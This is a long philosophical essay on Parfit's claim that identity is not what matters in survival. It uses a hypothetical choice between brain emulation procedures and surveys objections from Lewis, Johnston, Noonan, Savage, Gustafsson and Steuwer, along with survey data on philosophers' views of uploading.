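Ada may be unable to find out which view of identity is right. That prevents her from deciding about the scan only if her decision should depend on whether the person who wakes up will be her. Parfit imagines a man who would choose severe pain on any other day over mild pain on a Tuesday. His preference is irrational, because a pain's falling on a Tuesday is no reason to mind it more. Most people think they have an excellent reason to mind a pain more if it will be their own, and Parfit asks whether they do.

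What matters in survival is the relation to a future person that justifies this special concern. It is different from what makes a life go well, since Ada would still have a special reason to think now about her old age even if she expected it to be miserable.

### The argument from fission

Some people have lost the use of half their brain through a stroke or an injury, with little psychological change. Parfit supposes that each half of a patient's brain could support a full mental life on its own. In the Single Case, surgeons destroy one half and move the other into the empty skull of a body just like the patient's. If he could survive having his whole brain moved, and could survive losing half of it, it would be unreasonable to deny that he could survive losing one half and having the other moved. In the Double Case, the surgeons save both halves and put each into its own body like the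 patient's. Two people wake up, each with half of the patient's brain and all of his memories and character.

1. The patient's relation to each of the two people contains what matters in survival.
2. That relation is not identity.
3. So identity is not what matters in survival.

Step 1 rests on comparing the two operations. In the Single Case the patient survives, so his relation to the person who wakes up contains whatever matters. In the Double Case he stands in the same relation to that person. The only difference is that the surgeons also save the other half of his brain, and it is hard to see how that could take anything away from the first relation. Harold Noonan (2024), in *The Fission Argument for the Unimportance of Identity Cannot Be Correct*, rejects the argument as a whole but thinks this step has a good defence, namely that a patient who had to choose between the two operations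 would have no reason to prefer the Single Case.

It still sounds wrong that everything that matters could be preserved if the patient doesn't survive. Parfit imagines a community where every couple has exactly two children, who are always twins, and any child whose twin dies suffers psychological damage. People there believe it matters greatly for a child to have a twin. Then some couples start having triplets. Strictly speaking, these children have no twin, but only because each has two siblings, and their parents would be foolish to grieve. Having at least one sibling was what mattered. Similarly, Parfit thinks, what matters to the patient is that at least one living person will be continuous with him.

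Some people would mind division because two people would then have claims on one house, one job and one marriage. The philosopher Peter Unger regrets the "loss of focus" that division would bring. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* (1976), Parfit allows that a person might reasonably think division not quite as good as ordinary survival, but he denies that it could be as bad as death. Similarly, someone may feel that being married twice isn't quite as good as being married once, but it would be absurd to say that it amounts to remaining single.

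Ada can conclude from the argument only that if the one emulation in (b) would give her what matters, each of the two in (c) would too. Both survivors in the Double Case have living brain tissue from the patient, so his psychology continues through its normal cause. Neither of Ada's emulations contains any of her brain. Someone could accept all three steps and still hold, as Unger does, that what matters is the continued existence of enough of the brain to support minimal psychological functioning. Parfit makes this point himself, in reply to Brueckner's complaint that he had assumed the importance of Relation R in order to prove it. Whether the emulation in (b) would give Ada what matters depends on which relation takes the place of identity.

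### Three versions of the second step

Parfit's own view complicates Step 2, which looks obvious because one person cannot be two. He believes that the question "will I be either of them?" has no true answer in the Double Case. If so, it isn't simply true that the relation is not identity. Brueckner suspected that the argument undermined itself, because Parfit seemed to rely on the lack of an answer to show that identity is unimportant, and then to say that there is an answer after all because identity is unimportant. Parfit replies that the argument never needed the question to lack an answer. Step 2 can take any of three forms.

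- It is determinately true that the relation is not identity. This needs a concept of a person that already rules out branching, as the formula "Relation R + uniqueness" does. Brueckner prefers this version, and Parfit concedes that it might make the argument stronger, but he doesn't think that our concept contains any such rule.
- It is not determinately true that the relation is identity. This needs only a concept that leaves the case open. But to reach the conclusion, one must also assume that a relation which is not determinately identity would lack something if identity were what mattered.
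- It is an empty question whether the relation is identity, and calling it non-identity would not be a factual mistake. This needs reductionism, because the two descriptions must fit a single outcome.

Swinburne would reject all three. If the patient has a soul, he may be one of the two people and not the other, and only his relation to the person he is would then give him what matters.

Mark Johnston, who does not appeal to souls, accepts step 1 but objects to the version in which the relation is merely not determinately identity. According to Parfit, Johnston holds that identity would be unimportant only if the patient's relation to the two people were determinately *not* identity. Parfit finds this implausible. If it would matter greatly that I am determinately dead, he asks, why would it not matter that I am not determinately alive?

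Johnston's position is consistent. On this view, a future person has full value if they are determinately me or if no fact settles whether they are me, and no value if they are determinately someone else. But the position does not explain why the indeterminate case has full value. If identity were the source of the importance, we would expect some loss of value when identity is indefinite. The simpler explanation is that the importance comes from something else, which is present in both cases with full value. This is a reason to prefer Parfit's view, but it does not refute Johnston's.

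### Lewis's overlapping persons

The American philosopher David Lewis hoped to avoid the choice between identity and continuity by counting people differently. He treats a person as a series of stages, where a stage is a person during some period. Call the stage before the operation S and the two later stages S1 and S2. Lewis thinks that the Double Case involves two people from the start:

- C1, who consists of S followed by S1
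- C2, who consists of S followed by S2

The two people share the stage S before the division, as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac before they fork. There seems to be only one patient in the waiting room because we ordinarily count people as one if they have been identical up to that time. Nobody divides, so nobody has to be identical to two people. Lewis adds that two stages stand in Relation R, the relevant kind of continuity, exactly when a single person has both of them. He concludes that we can agree with philosophers that continuity is what matters and with common sense that identity is.

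Parfit replies by asking what C1 should hope for. C1's present stage, S, stands in Relation R to S2, so if Relation R is what matters, S2 gives C1 what matters in survival. But S2 is a stage of C2, not of C1. C1 therefore has what matters through a relation to somebody else's future, and that relation can't be identity. If S1 lasts for an hour after the operation and S2 lasts for forty years, C1 has forty years to look forward to judged by Relation R, but only an hour judged by identity.

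Parfit argues that Lewis's mistake involves two requirements that are easy to confuse. Lewis shows that stages related by R are always stages of *some* one person. His thesis requires that the stages R-related to any stage of a given person are all and only the stages of *that* person. The two requirements are equivalent if people never share stages, but Lewis's solution depends on people sharing stages.

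Lewis answered in a 1983 postscript that C1 and C2 have all their thoughts in common before the operation, so neither can form a wish about himself alone. They share the wish "let us survive", which comes true if at least one of them does. This keeps Lewis's view consistent but gives up much of what he set out to save. He now tells a patient to care whether anyone who shares his present stage will be alive, whereas the common-sense concern is whether *he* will be. Parfit had already remarked that sharing a present stage with someone is a peculiarly close relation but not identity.

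Other ways of counting the survivors also separate identity from continuity. In 1971 Parfit considered describing the two survivors as one person with two bodies and a divided mind. On that description, S1 and S2 belong to the same person although Relation R does not hold between them. *Fission, sameness, and survival* argues that, by Parfit's own definitions, Relation R does hold across the branches as well as along them. A chain of strong connections does run from S1 back to S and then forward to S2, but Parfit, answering a similar objection from Brueckner, allows such chains to run in only one direction in time. This restriction is sensible because, without it, an emulation in (c) that an operator was about to switch off would have to count the other emulation as its own future.

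### The argument from below

Some readers will not want to change their view of their own lives because of an imaginary case like fission. Parfit has another argument that applies to every case, including an ordinary night's sleep.

1. Other facts make up a person's identity over time, and there is nothing more to it.
2. When other facts make up a fact in this way, only they can be important, rationally or morally.
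3. So identity itself cannot be important. If anything is, it must be one or more of the facts that make identity up.

Parfit's main example is a man who is partly paralysed by a damaged spine and whose identical twin is dying of a brain disease. When the twin's brain fails, surgeons could graft the paralysed man's head onto the twin's healthy body. People who believe that a person lasts exactly as long as his body must say that the paralysed man would die, and that the twin would wake up with his brother's head and mistakenly believe he was his brother. Parfit replies that this death would consist in the replacement of everything below the neck, and nobody thinks it terrible in itself for a brain to get its blood from a different heart. If the replacement doesn't matter, and the death is nothing more than the replacement, then the death doesn't matter either, and the man should accept the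 operation.

Johnston calls this an Argument from Below and answers it with an Argument from Above. He holds that a higher-level fact can matter even if the lower-level facts do not matter in themselves. The lower-level facts then matter only because they make up something that matters.

Parfit tests the two arguments on a patient who is irreversibly unconscious but whose heart still beats. The patient's being alive just consists in facts about his heart and other organs. Arguing from below, we ask whether it is good for the patient or anyone else that these organs keep working. If it isn't, it doesn't matter that he is alive. Arguing from above, we say that it is good to be alive, so it is good that his heart goes on beating, even for years. Parfit thinks that arguing from above gives words more importance than the world. Once we know that the patient's heart is beating, we learn nothing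 more about what is happening to him when we are told he is alive, only that the word "alive" applies.

Parfit describes a traveller who knows that she will feel seasick on a Channel crossing. She may wonder whether seasickness counts as pain, but she already knows what the crossing will be like, so the answer gives her no new reason to dread it. A patient who asks a doctor whether a treatment will be painful is asking about something she doesn't know. Parfit thinks that people who know all the continuities and still ask "will it be me?" are like the traveller but believe they are like the patient.

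Johnston's second objection is that the argument from below proves too much. If physicalism is true, every fact consists in facts about fundamental particles. No particle's movement matters in itself, so the argument would imply that nothing matters. Parfit answers that the second step of his argument applies only where the relation between the facts is conceptual, so that anyone who knew the lower-level facts and understood the concepts could work out the higher-level fact. The continuities are related to identity in this way, as trees are to a copse, but nobody could work out everything about a person from the movements of particles and a grasp of ordinary concepts.

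The reply refutes the charge of nihilism, but the narrower principle still needs support, and Parfit supports it mostly with examples. To resist it, Johnston needs a conceptual fact that matters even though the facts beneath it, taken together, do not. Parfit makes such facts look unlikely, but people who oppose stopping the unconscious patient's heart believe they have found one, and Parfit's charge that they are too impressed by the word "kill" will not persuade them.

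The disagreement affects how people think about dying. Parfit redescribes his own death as the fact that, after a certain time, no experiences will be directly causally related to his brain or connected in certain ways to his present experiences. Described this way, he writes, his death seems to disappear. Hummel's *Survival by Redescription* uses the Argument from Above to challenge this consolation. If an event can be bad whatever the value of its constituents, death could be bad even if Relation R matters and some of it continues. Ada could then know every continuity in (b) and still overlook what was bad about it.

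### Olson's objection and Noonan's extension of it

Olson's charge that Parfit relies on an unstated and undefended view about material things applies directly to the fission argument. Noonan explains that Olson has in mind a "capacious ontology", on which every matter-filled region of space-time contains a thing with exactly those boundaries. On this view, one thing in the waiting room will end at the operation. Another, made of the same matter for now, will continue as the left-hand survivor, and a third as the right-hand one.

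If he does, the ontology undermines his argument. The comparison was meant to find identity in the Single Case and only continuity in the Double Case. But if the capacious ontology is true, then in both cases someone who was there before the operation must still be there after it, so the comparison cannot show that continuity would matter without identity.

Parfit wanted to show that identity is *never* what matters and that only some sort of psychological continuity is. Olson concludes that Parfit can establish at most the much weaker claim that a person has special reason to care about someone's future either because she will be that person or because someone who now coincides with her will be. If so, it always matters that somebody survives, as it does in Lewis's wish that "we" survive. Olson expects people to find this baffling, but he doubts that it would change how they think about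 value.

Noonan thinks the fission argument fails even without the capacious ontology. He holds that people, like dogs and ships, cannot go out of existence merely because their relations to other things change. When Prince John pardons the Merry Men, the number of outlaws in Sherwood Forest falls from a hundred to zero, but nothing has happened to the men themselves. The surgeons treat the half-brain they save in the Single Case exactly the same way in the Double Case, and the cases differ only in what happens to the other half. Noonan concludes that if someone lives through the Single Case, someone must live through the Double Case too.

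This principle is attractive, but the same reasoning applies to the other half of the brain, so two people should live through the Double Case. Since they are different people afterwards, it seems that they were different people beforehand, which returns us to Lewis's view that there were two people in the waiting room. Parfit objected that the patient before division is like any ordinary person, and that Lewis calls him two people only because of what will happen later. He compared this to claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945. A reader has to decide whether it is harder to accept that two people sat in one chair or that a person ceases to exist because of what surgeons do in the next room.

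Noonan also says that any version of the argument must assume that there is no identity in the Double Case. This is too strong, because the second and third versions of step 2 need only the premise that nothing settles whether there is. Noonan could answer that his principle does settle it. The dispute would then be about whether the principle is part of our concept of a person or a proposal for tidying that concept. Noonan says, citing Olson, that the argument from below also depends on the capacious ontology. The head graft example gives some reason to doubt this, because Parfit aims it at people who think that a person simply is a body, and they need not believe in coinciding things.

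The principle counts against the popular formula on which Ada survives (b) but not (c). Everything that happens to the first emulation in (b) also happens to the first emulation in (c). If the first emulation in (b) is a continuation of Ada, it is odd that starting a second computer elsewhere should end her life.

### The life trajectory theory

Heidi Savage agrees with Parfit that identity is not what matters but denies that division preserves what does. Her 2023 paper, also called *What Matters in Survival*, starts from Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user endless pleasant but illusory experiences. A person who enters it keeps her memories and character, so her psychological continuity is intact. Savage thinks many people would still be horrified by the prospect and would see the user as a mere likeness of the person who went in. She attributes the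 horror to the loss of autonomy. Someone who is wrong about everything around her cannot direct her own life, and Savage holds that being able to do so is part of being a person.

On this account, what matters includes the continuation of a life trajectory, the path someone takes through an external environment. Savage picks out a trajectory by relational properties a person can never lose, such as being her father's second-born child or the sole author of a certain paper. A successor who is a different person cannot literally have written the paper, so Savage borrows the idea behind quasi-memory and requires only a quasi-counterpart of the property. A successor has this if she remembers writing the paper, accepts the credit for it, receives that credit from others, and is the only person who can do so.

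Division fails this test. Both survivors would remember writing the paper, but they cannot both be its sole author. They could be co-authors, but Savage replies that being a co-author is a different property. Neither survivor can take up the patient's whole place in the world, so neither gives him what matters. An emulation in (b) could pass if other people treated it as Ada's successor, and Savage allows that a shared virtual world with predictable laws might count as an external environment. The emulations in (c) could not pass.

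Savage considers the objection that this begs the question, since a theory built on properties that only one person can have is bound to exclude division. She replies that she didn't start with such properties but arrived at them by considering the value of personhood. But the experience machine seems to show only that a person needs *some* real contact with the world, and each survivor of a division would have that. Both could hold accurate beliefs, make plans and carry them out. The need for autonomy doesn't imply that a successor must also inherit the patient's position without a rival.

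A related objection is that losing sole credit for a paper would be annoying, but it is hard to believe that it could deprive someone of what matters in survival. The 2018 draft of *What Matters in Survival* replies that we should separate caring about survival from caring about having a life worth living. A man may feel that life without one of his fingernails would not be worth living, but he would still survive its loss. Savage treats sole authorship as a matter of survival because she thinks permanent relational properties are part of what a person is. Parfit would presumably treat it, like the fingernail, as a matter of having a life worth living.

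The draft also discusses a case in which a person's whole world divides, so that each survivor wakes up among duplicates of everyone and everything. Each could then be the only claimant to the paper in her own world, so under the theory both could seemingly preserve what matters. Savage finds it unclear what to say about this case and suggests that the theory may apply only within a single world. The case suggests that division is a problem only because it usually brings competition.

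### Why the two claims are independent

Parfit holds that Ada's question is empty once she knows all the continuities, and that identity is not what matters. He often defends these claims together, but people can accept either without the other.

| | Identity matters | Identity does not matter |
|---|---|---|
| The question is empty once we know the continuities | Johnston, who argues from above; Lewis, who thinks that identity and Relation R coincide | Parfit; Savage, who adds that there can be only one successor |
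| The question is not empty | Swinburne, whose patient risks waking up as the wrong person | Someone who believes in souls but cares only about memory and character |

Even if a question about identity is empty, we need a further premise to conclude that identity doesn't matter. A doctor and her patient may know everything about his blood pressure, and it may still be an empty question whether he counts as healthy. It doesn't follow that health is unimportant. Parfit could reply that we value health only for what it consists in, such as freedom from pain and the ability to climb stairs. That reply is the argument from below, and someone who sides with Johnston will not accept it. So an AI that had established only that Ada's question was empty would not yet have grounds to tell her to stop caring about the answer.

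The inference also fails in the other direction, because identity might not matter even if every question about it had a definite answer. Leibniz asked what good it would do a man to become king of China if he had to forget everything he had been. If there are souls, the new king might have the man's soul, and so be him, without having anything the man had reason to look forward to. On the view that a person is a body, the paralysed man would not be the one who wakes up after the head graft. Parfit argues that he should go ahead even if that view is right.

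Parfit says that his conclusion about what matters would have stood even if he had come to think that the patient in the Double Case is determinately neither survivor. He also says that the case doesn't show that identity can be indeterminate, which is why he needed the Combined Spectrum. An animalist could therefore be certain that the emulation in (b) will not be Ada and still think that Ada has as much reason to care about its future as about her own.

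## Deciding which continuity carries the value

Ada can't use fission to decide what to look for in an emulation, because both survivors of the Double Case keep part of the patient's brain as well as his psychology. Parfit believes that if anything matters in the way people think identity does, it is Relation R with any cause, but he admits that he has to defend this in another way. He rejects Brueckner's suggestion that he declare the Replica on Mars to be the traveller and conclude that physical continuity can't matter. Parfit replies that someone who has just argued that identity is unimportant can hardly dismiss physical continuity on the ground that identity doesn't require it.

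There are four main candidates. The table applies them to Ada's procedures on the assumption that the emulations are conscious.

| What matters | (a) Gradual replacement | (b) One emulation | (c) Two emulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation R with any cause | Preserved | Preserved, with 95% of the connections | Preserved twice |
| Relation R with its normal cause | Preserved if devices can make up a brain | Lost | Lost |
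| Enough of the brain to support basic mental capacities | Preserved if devices can make up a brain | Lost | Lost |
| Continuity of consciousness | Preserved if the devices keep her conscious | Depends on what can bridge a gap in consciousness | As in (b), for each emulation |

### Any cause

Parfit asks why anyone should want to keep the same brain, when hardly anyone minds getting a new kidney. We treat the brain differently because memory, character and thought depend on it. If that is the reason, anything else that carried them would do. The cause of the continuity doesn't have to be reliable either. Parfit compares it to a treatment that usually fails but occasionally cures a patient completely. The few patients it cures are as healthy as if it always worked. Likewise, if a badly built scanner happened to make a perfect copy of Ada, she would have taken a foolish risk but lost nothing.

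This view is hardest to accept in the case of the traveller whom the scanner leaves on Earth with a damaged heart. His Replica will feel nothing when he dies. Parfit grants that the Replica's promises to look after his family and finish his book console the traveller only a little, but he denies that the traveller's prospect is almost as bad as ordinary death. He compares it to taking a sleeping pill that leaves a person awake for an hour but unable to remember the second half-hour the next morning. During that half-hour, it doesn't trouble the person much that nobody will ever remember what he is experiencing.

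The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the man who took the pill will wake up with the same brain. In *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?* (2021), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson points out another difficulty. Parfit thinks the dying traveller's relation to his Replica contains what matters, but the relation between two survivors of a division who both live for a long time does not. Gustafsson finds this somewhat arbitrary, and Parfit admits it is hard to believe. If Ada's scanner left her with a week to live, she could take comfort in the emulation's future, but apparently not if it left her with twenty years.

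It is also unclear why there has to be a cause at all. Suppose that a stranger, by pure luck, has a character and apparent memories exactly like Ada's. If only the effect matters, the stranger should be as good as an emulation. Parfit's writings can be read either way, but Gustafsson reports that, according to the philosopher Jeff McMahan, Parfit leaned towards requiring no causal dependence when asked. On that view, the scan would be unnecessary if something just like Ada turned up anyway.

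Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, suggests a better answer. He thinks causation matters only because the first-personal connections we care about cannot exist without it. A first-personal connection links two mental states that both present the world from the inside, as when someone quasi-remembers giving a speech rather than hearing one, or when an intention leads directly to an action. These connections distinguish one person's mind from others, whereas many people share traits such as a quick temper or a love of acting. The lucky double has none of these connections, but an emulation could have thousands, so Steuwer's answer would let Ada value a working scan without valuing a chance resemblance.

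### The same brain

Those who insist that psychological continuity must have its normal cause can handle the cases of the dying traveller and the lucky double, since neither the Replica nor the double has the right brain. But, as Gustafsson points out, they need to explain why psychological continuity should justify special concern when a brain carries it and not when something else does. McMahan proposes that the psychological connections matter if enough of the brain that realises them continues to exist. A sceptic will ask why the brain's continued existence should make the difference.

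Peter Unger can explain this more easily because he doesn't start from memories and requires only enough of the brain for minimal psychological functioning. Dementia provides the best argument for his view. Suppose a man learns that he will lose every memory and plan he now has, and that someone will then torture him. He would be terrified, and it would be odd to tell him that he was worrying about a stranger. McMahan also thinks that people have reason to be concerned about themselves in late Alzheimer's disease, when no psychological continuity is left. If that is right, the fear must depend on something more basic than memory, and the brain's continuing ability to think and feel is an obvious candidate.

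The Physical Spectrum is a problem for this view, because the patient wakes up with the same mind however many of his cells the surgeons replace. If enough of the original brain has to survive, there must be a percentage at which the person who wakes up stops being of any special concern to the patient. Counting only one crucial part of the brain doesn't help, because, as Parfit remarks, the surgeons could replace different percentages of that part. A defender of the view could say instead that the value declines as the original cells disappear. But then a patient with half his cells replaced would have only half as much reason to dread tomorrow's pain, although the person who wakes up will feel all of it.

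Ada's procedure (a) raises the same difficulty, unless electronic devices can count as parts of her brain. In (b) and (c), none of her brain is left, so on Unger's view even a perfect scan would give her nothing that matters.

### The same stream of consciousness

Gustafsson prefers a fourth view, that phenomenal continuity is the relation that matters. Two experiences are phenomenally connected when someone has them together in a single conscious state, as a listener hears one note of a tune along with the note just before it. Overlapping connections make up a stream of consciousness. The view fits the way people fear pain. Ada is afraid of feeling the pain, not of someone with her beliefs being hurt.

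Ada's stream of consciousness seems to stop whenever she sleeps without dreaming, though, and she doesn't think of this as dying. Gustafsson has argued elsewhere that phenomenal continuity can hold across dreamless sleep, and how it holds matters for Ada. If her evening and morning experiences belong together because one brain kept its capacity for experience all night, then (b) breaks the stream for good. If the first experience after the gap only has to carry on from the last one before it, the emulation may qualify. So even someone who is sure that consciousness is what matters could be unsure about uploading.

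A stream of consciousness can also divide. Surgeons treating severe epilepsy have cut the fibres that join the two halves of the brain, and the patients then seem to have two separate centres of awareness. In Parfit's simplified version of the tests done on these patients, a patient looks at a screen that is red on the left and blue on the right. When psychologists ask which colour he sees, one hand writes "red" and the other writes "blue".

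Parfit then imagines a student who can divide his mind by raising an eyebrow. With fifteen minutes of a physics exam left, he separates the two halves of his brain, works on a different calculation in each for ten minutes, and reunites them to copy out the better result. Each stream of consciousness seems to him to continue directly from the single stream before it, and afterwards he remembers doing each calculation without being aware of the other. If this is possible, choosing consciousness over memory doesn't restore the one-to-one relation that people expected from identity. Ada could not rule out the emulations in (c) merely because there were two of them.

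### Gustafsson's argument against purely psychological accounts

Gustafsson agrees with Parfit that identity is not what matters. One of his reasons comes from a series of surgeries like the Combined Spectrum. In the middle of the series, the patient seems to have what matters only to a limited degree, but identity doesn't come in degrees. Gustafsson also denies that what matters is purely psychological continuity, which doesn't have to run through a continuing brain. His argument uses a case of division, whose two survivors he calls Lefty and Righty.

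1. If chains of connection can run backwards in time as well as forwards, one of them runs from Lefty back to the patient and then forwards to Righty in old age. Lefty would then have the special concern for Righty's old age that people have for their own, and that is implausible.
2. If chains can only run forwards and only memories count, nothing connects the man in the forgotten half-hour after his sleeping pill to the person who wakes up in his bed. He should be as upset as if he had learned that the pill was a fatal poison, which is absurd.
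3. If lasting beliefs and desires count as well, the man is connected to the person who wakes up. But if they can have any cause, Lefty could publish a philosophy paper that converted Righty to his most fundamental beliefs, and enough such influence would give him a special stake in Righty's old age.
4. To exclude connections as trivial as these, we have to require that they run through a continuing brain.
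5. So no purely psychological continuity is what matters in survival.

A stricter requirement on causes would not rule out the backwards-running chains. The patient has what matters in his relation to Lefty and also in his relation to Righty, so both links must already have the right kind of cause, and together they make up the unwanted chain. Another possible repair is a rule against branching. Gustafsson replies that such a rule makes some sense in an account of identity, which is one-to-one as a matter of logic, but not in an account of what matters, which can hold between one person and several.

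The fourth step is the easiest to resist. The philosophy paper example shows that some causes are of the wrong kind, but a scanner works differently. Righty comes to share Lefty's beliefs by reading a persuasive argument, and he gains none of Lefty's memories or intentions. A working scanner would copy them. Steuwer was not replying to Gustafsson, but his requirement of first-personal connections would exclude the paper's influence without mentioning a brain. It may also handle the sleeping pill example. If the man went to bed meaning to phone his sister, that intention can still lead him to phone her in the morning, even though he has forgotten the half-hour before he fell asleep.

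Gustafsson objects to this by asking what makes a particular belief persist rather than be replaced by another with the same content. If a belief can persist only through continuity in space and time, then an account built on persisting beliefs is ultimately a physical one. The question of whether a scan preserves Ada's intentions or makes new ones just like them is very close to the question she began with. If Gustafsson is right, she can't be confident that an upload would give her what matters, even if she knew that it was conscious.

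### Connectedness or continuity

People who accept Relation R still have to decide how much weight to give psychological connectedness and how much to give continuity. Connectedness weakens over the years, while continuity holds in full or not at all. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of a person's psychological connections last through each decade. Ada at thirty will then share about 17% of her connections with herself at eighty (0.7 to the fifth power). If her reason for concern shrank in proportion, a pain at eighty would matter to her about a sixth as much as the same pain today, and she would have less reason to save for a pension. If only continuity matters, she has as much reason to care about her old age as about next week.

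Parfit gives weight to connectedness because people want to keep their memories and some of their traits, and don't want their lives to be a string of unrelated episodes. Steuwer replies that this confuses two senses of "what matters". It matters to parents that their children do well, but they don't stop loving a child who fails. In the same way, a woman may dread Alzheimer's disease because it will destroy her memories. But if she heard that someone would torture her after she had developed it, she would be as horrified as if she were going to stay well. She cares about being connected to her future self, but her concern for that self doesn't depend on the connection.

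Steuwer's other examples involve changes for the better. A young woman from a working-class family is deciding whether to go to university and expects it to change her a great deal. If concern follows connectedness, she should discount the benefits because they will go to someone less connected to her. People who work to improve their characters would also have less reason to try the more they expected to succeed. David Shoemaker has objected that the intention to improve is itself a strong connection between the earlier and later selves. Steuwer answers with the example of a man who has a child for other reasons but foresees that parenthood will make him more responsible. He doesn't intend the improvement, but it gives him no reason to care less about the father he will become.

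These examples make it hard to believe that only connectedness matters, but continuity has problems too. If engineers made a hundred successive copies instead of fourteen, the last would keep about 0.6% of Ada's connections but would still be psychologically continuous with her. It is hard to see why she should care about that copy as much as about herself tomorrow.

Continuity also has a threshold of one half, so a scan that kept 51% would preserve it and one that kept 49% would break it. If continuity carried all the value, those two percentage points would determine whether all of the value was kept or none. Gustafsson, following Brueckner, remarks that a threshold makes some sense in an account of identity, which is all or nothing, but much less in an account of what matters. His series of surgeries can also be used against Steuwer. If identity can't be what matters because it has no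 degrees, continuity seems to fail for the same reason.

Continuity could be treated as a matter of degree. The philosopher David Brink suggests that a chain is stronger when its individual links are stronger. Steuwer objects that, if a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, St Paul counts as less continuous with his earlier self, because he changed once and suddenly on the road to Damascus, than someone who ended up just as different through many smaller, erratic changes.

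Our horror at the prospect of being tortured after developing Alzheimer's may not support psychological continuity either. Steuwer leaves aside the last stage of the disease, when no connections to the earlier life remain, but most people would fear torture then too. If that fear is reasonable, it supports Unger's view or the continuity of consciousness. Steuwer needs a reason to trust our fear of torture in the early stages but not in the last.

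### The extreme claim

The candidates so far are competing explanations of why Ada should be specially concerned about her future. Some philosophers think that none of them succeeds if there is no further fact of identity. Parfit calls this the extreme claim. The rival moderate claim is that Relation R does give us a reason for special concern.

Hummel (2018), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, traces the extreme claim to Joseph Butler, who complained in 1736 that if Locke were right, tomorrow's self would merely resemble today's, and we would be wrong to take an interest in what happened to it. Swinburne argues that continuities are worth nothing in themselves. If they are all there is to a person, he asks, why would it be wrong to kill people and replace them with newly bred ones who had healthier bodies and happier memories? Butler and Swinburne both think we plainly have reason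 to care about our futures, so they treat the extreme claim as a reason to reject reductionism. Someone convinced of reductionism could instead give up the concern.

Parfit thinks the extreme claim is defensible. People ordinarily think their concern rests on a deep fact about who will have the experience, and overlapping memories may seem like a poor substitute for that fact. The argument from fission doesn't help, because it shows only that division is about as good as ordinary survival. It leaves open whether ordinary survival is worth any special concern.

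A reductionist can deny that there is a deep fact of identity and still hold that we have reason to be specially concerned about our own futures. We care specially about the people we love, though no deep fact of identity joins us to them, so other relations can be a reason for special concern. Parfit doubts that this settles the matter. News that someone he loves will suffer might distress him more than news of his own suffering, but he doesn't *anticipate* the other person's pain. He reports that he has found no argument that refutes either the claim that we have reason for special concern about our own futures or the claim that we don't.

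Souls may not justify concern for one's future any better. Hummel quotes Jennifer Whiting, who says that her soul would differ from anyone else's only through her experiences, memories and intentions, and that without them it would be nothing to her. Locke had observed that having the soul of Nestor, the old king in Homer, would give a man no stake in Nestor's actions unless he was conscious of them. If these replies are right, believers in a further fact also have trouble justifying this concern. Hummel also distinguishes having no reason to care about one's own future from having no more reason to care about it than about anyone else's. Ada could accept that she has no *special* reason to protect her future self and still want that person to be well.

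The extreme claim would not give her a reason to prefer her present body to an upload. If it is true, she has no special reason for concern about whoever wakes up in her body tomorrow or about the emulation, so the scan can't take such a reason away.

### How much changes in ethics

Parfit expected his view to change moral theory as well as personal prudence. Utilitarians want to maximise total well-being, and a standard objection is that they ignore the separateness of persons. A woman may reasonably endure a painful operation for her own later health, but hurting her for somebody else's health is much harder to justify. Suikkanen, in *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories*, sets out three ways Parfit thought reductionism weakens this objection. Steuwer answers each of them while granting, for the sake of argument, that identity is not what matters.

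Parfit thought that a life is less unified than we supposed, so that its stages are somewhat like different people. Steuwer replies that this follows only if connectedness is what counts, since continuity unites a whole life. Parfit also thought that, without a further fact, other people are closer to us than we had believed. But friends who share beliefs and habits don't share first-personal memories and intentions, and Steuwer knows of no way for separate people to share these at present.

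Finally, Parfit suggests that there is less to being a person than we assume, so facts about persons deserve less weight. Steuwer compares the *Mona Lisa*, which consists of pigments and oil on a poplar panel. We could describe the pigments without mentioning the painting, but nobody concludes that the painting is unimportant. The relations between the parts can matter even if the parts do not. John Broome has argued that the relations within a life add no value, because a world with one person seems no better than a world with two people who each live half of her life. Steuwer answers that projects and ambitions take time to carry out, so cutting a life into short enough pieces would destroy something of value.

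Steuwer concludes that we can keep the separateness of persons without first deciding whether identity or Relation R is what matters. His defence relies on the fact that people don't currently divide, so psychological continuity and identity always go together. Procedure (c) would change that. Suikkanen distinguishes adding up well-being moment by moment, which requires no facts about who is who, from adding it up life by life. Anyone using the second method after (c) would have to decide whether Ada's first decades belong to the life of one emulation, both or neither. A court would have to decide something similar if the two emulations made competing claims on her savings.

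### A dispute about value

Parfit, Unger and Gustafsson could agree about what happened to every cell and every memory in Ada's scan and still disagree about whether she had reason to look forward to waking up. More evidence about the emulation, such as whether it is conscious, would help her, but she could not find out by measurement whether a memory is worth less when a computer carries it. Philosophers argue about that by testing principles against cases, and someone can reject Parfit's verdict on the dying traveller without misunderstanding how the scanner works.

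Some answers may still be better than others. Hummel borrows Sharon Street's distinction between two conceptions of reasons. On the first, some truths about what people have reason to care about hold whatever those people value. Ada could then know everything about the procedure and still be wrong to go ahead. On the second, her reasons depend on her own values and what follows from them together with the facts. Ada and her sister could then have the same scan, with the same results, and only one of them might have reason to be glad of it.

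## What studies show about people's concern for their future

If Ada's reasons depend on her own values, anyone who has to tell her what matters in an upload may want to know what people value when they think about their futures. Philosophers and psychologists have asked thousands of people versions of her question. In most of these studies they asked who somebody is after a change, and in only a few did they ask how much anyone cares about the person who results. Parfit argued that reasonable concern for a future person doesn't have to depend on being that person, so findings about identity can't be treated as findings about concern.

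### What philosophers and neuroscientists expect

In late 2020, Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, to answer up to 100 questions, and 1,785 (23%) finished the survey (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023). When asked about a teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller out of new matter, 35.2% accepted or leaned towards "survival" and 40.1% towards "death". When asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, the figures were 27.5% for survival and 54.2% for death.

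The two sets of figures come from different groups. Everyone was asked the teletransporter question, but only a random sixth were assigned the uploading question, and most of the roughly 1,000 people who answered it had volunteered for extra questions. Bourget and Chalmers warn that this may have biased the results. The comparison suggests that philosophers are less likely to think a person would survive in a computer than in a body of new cells, but it doesn't show how many would answer the two questions differently.

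Far more respondents (43.7%) favoured a psychological view of personal identity than thought that a person would survive uploading. Some who favoured that view but didn't think the person would survive may believe that psychological continuity needs its normal cause, and others may doubt that an emulation would have a mind at all. The uploading question did not specify whether the emulation was conscious, and only 39.2% of those who answered a separate question accepted that some future AI systems would be conscious. "Death" could therefore mean either that nobody would wake up or that somebody else would, and Ada needs to know which.

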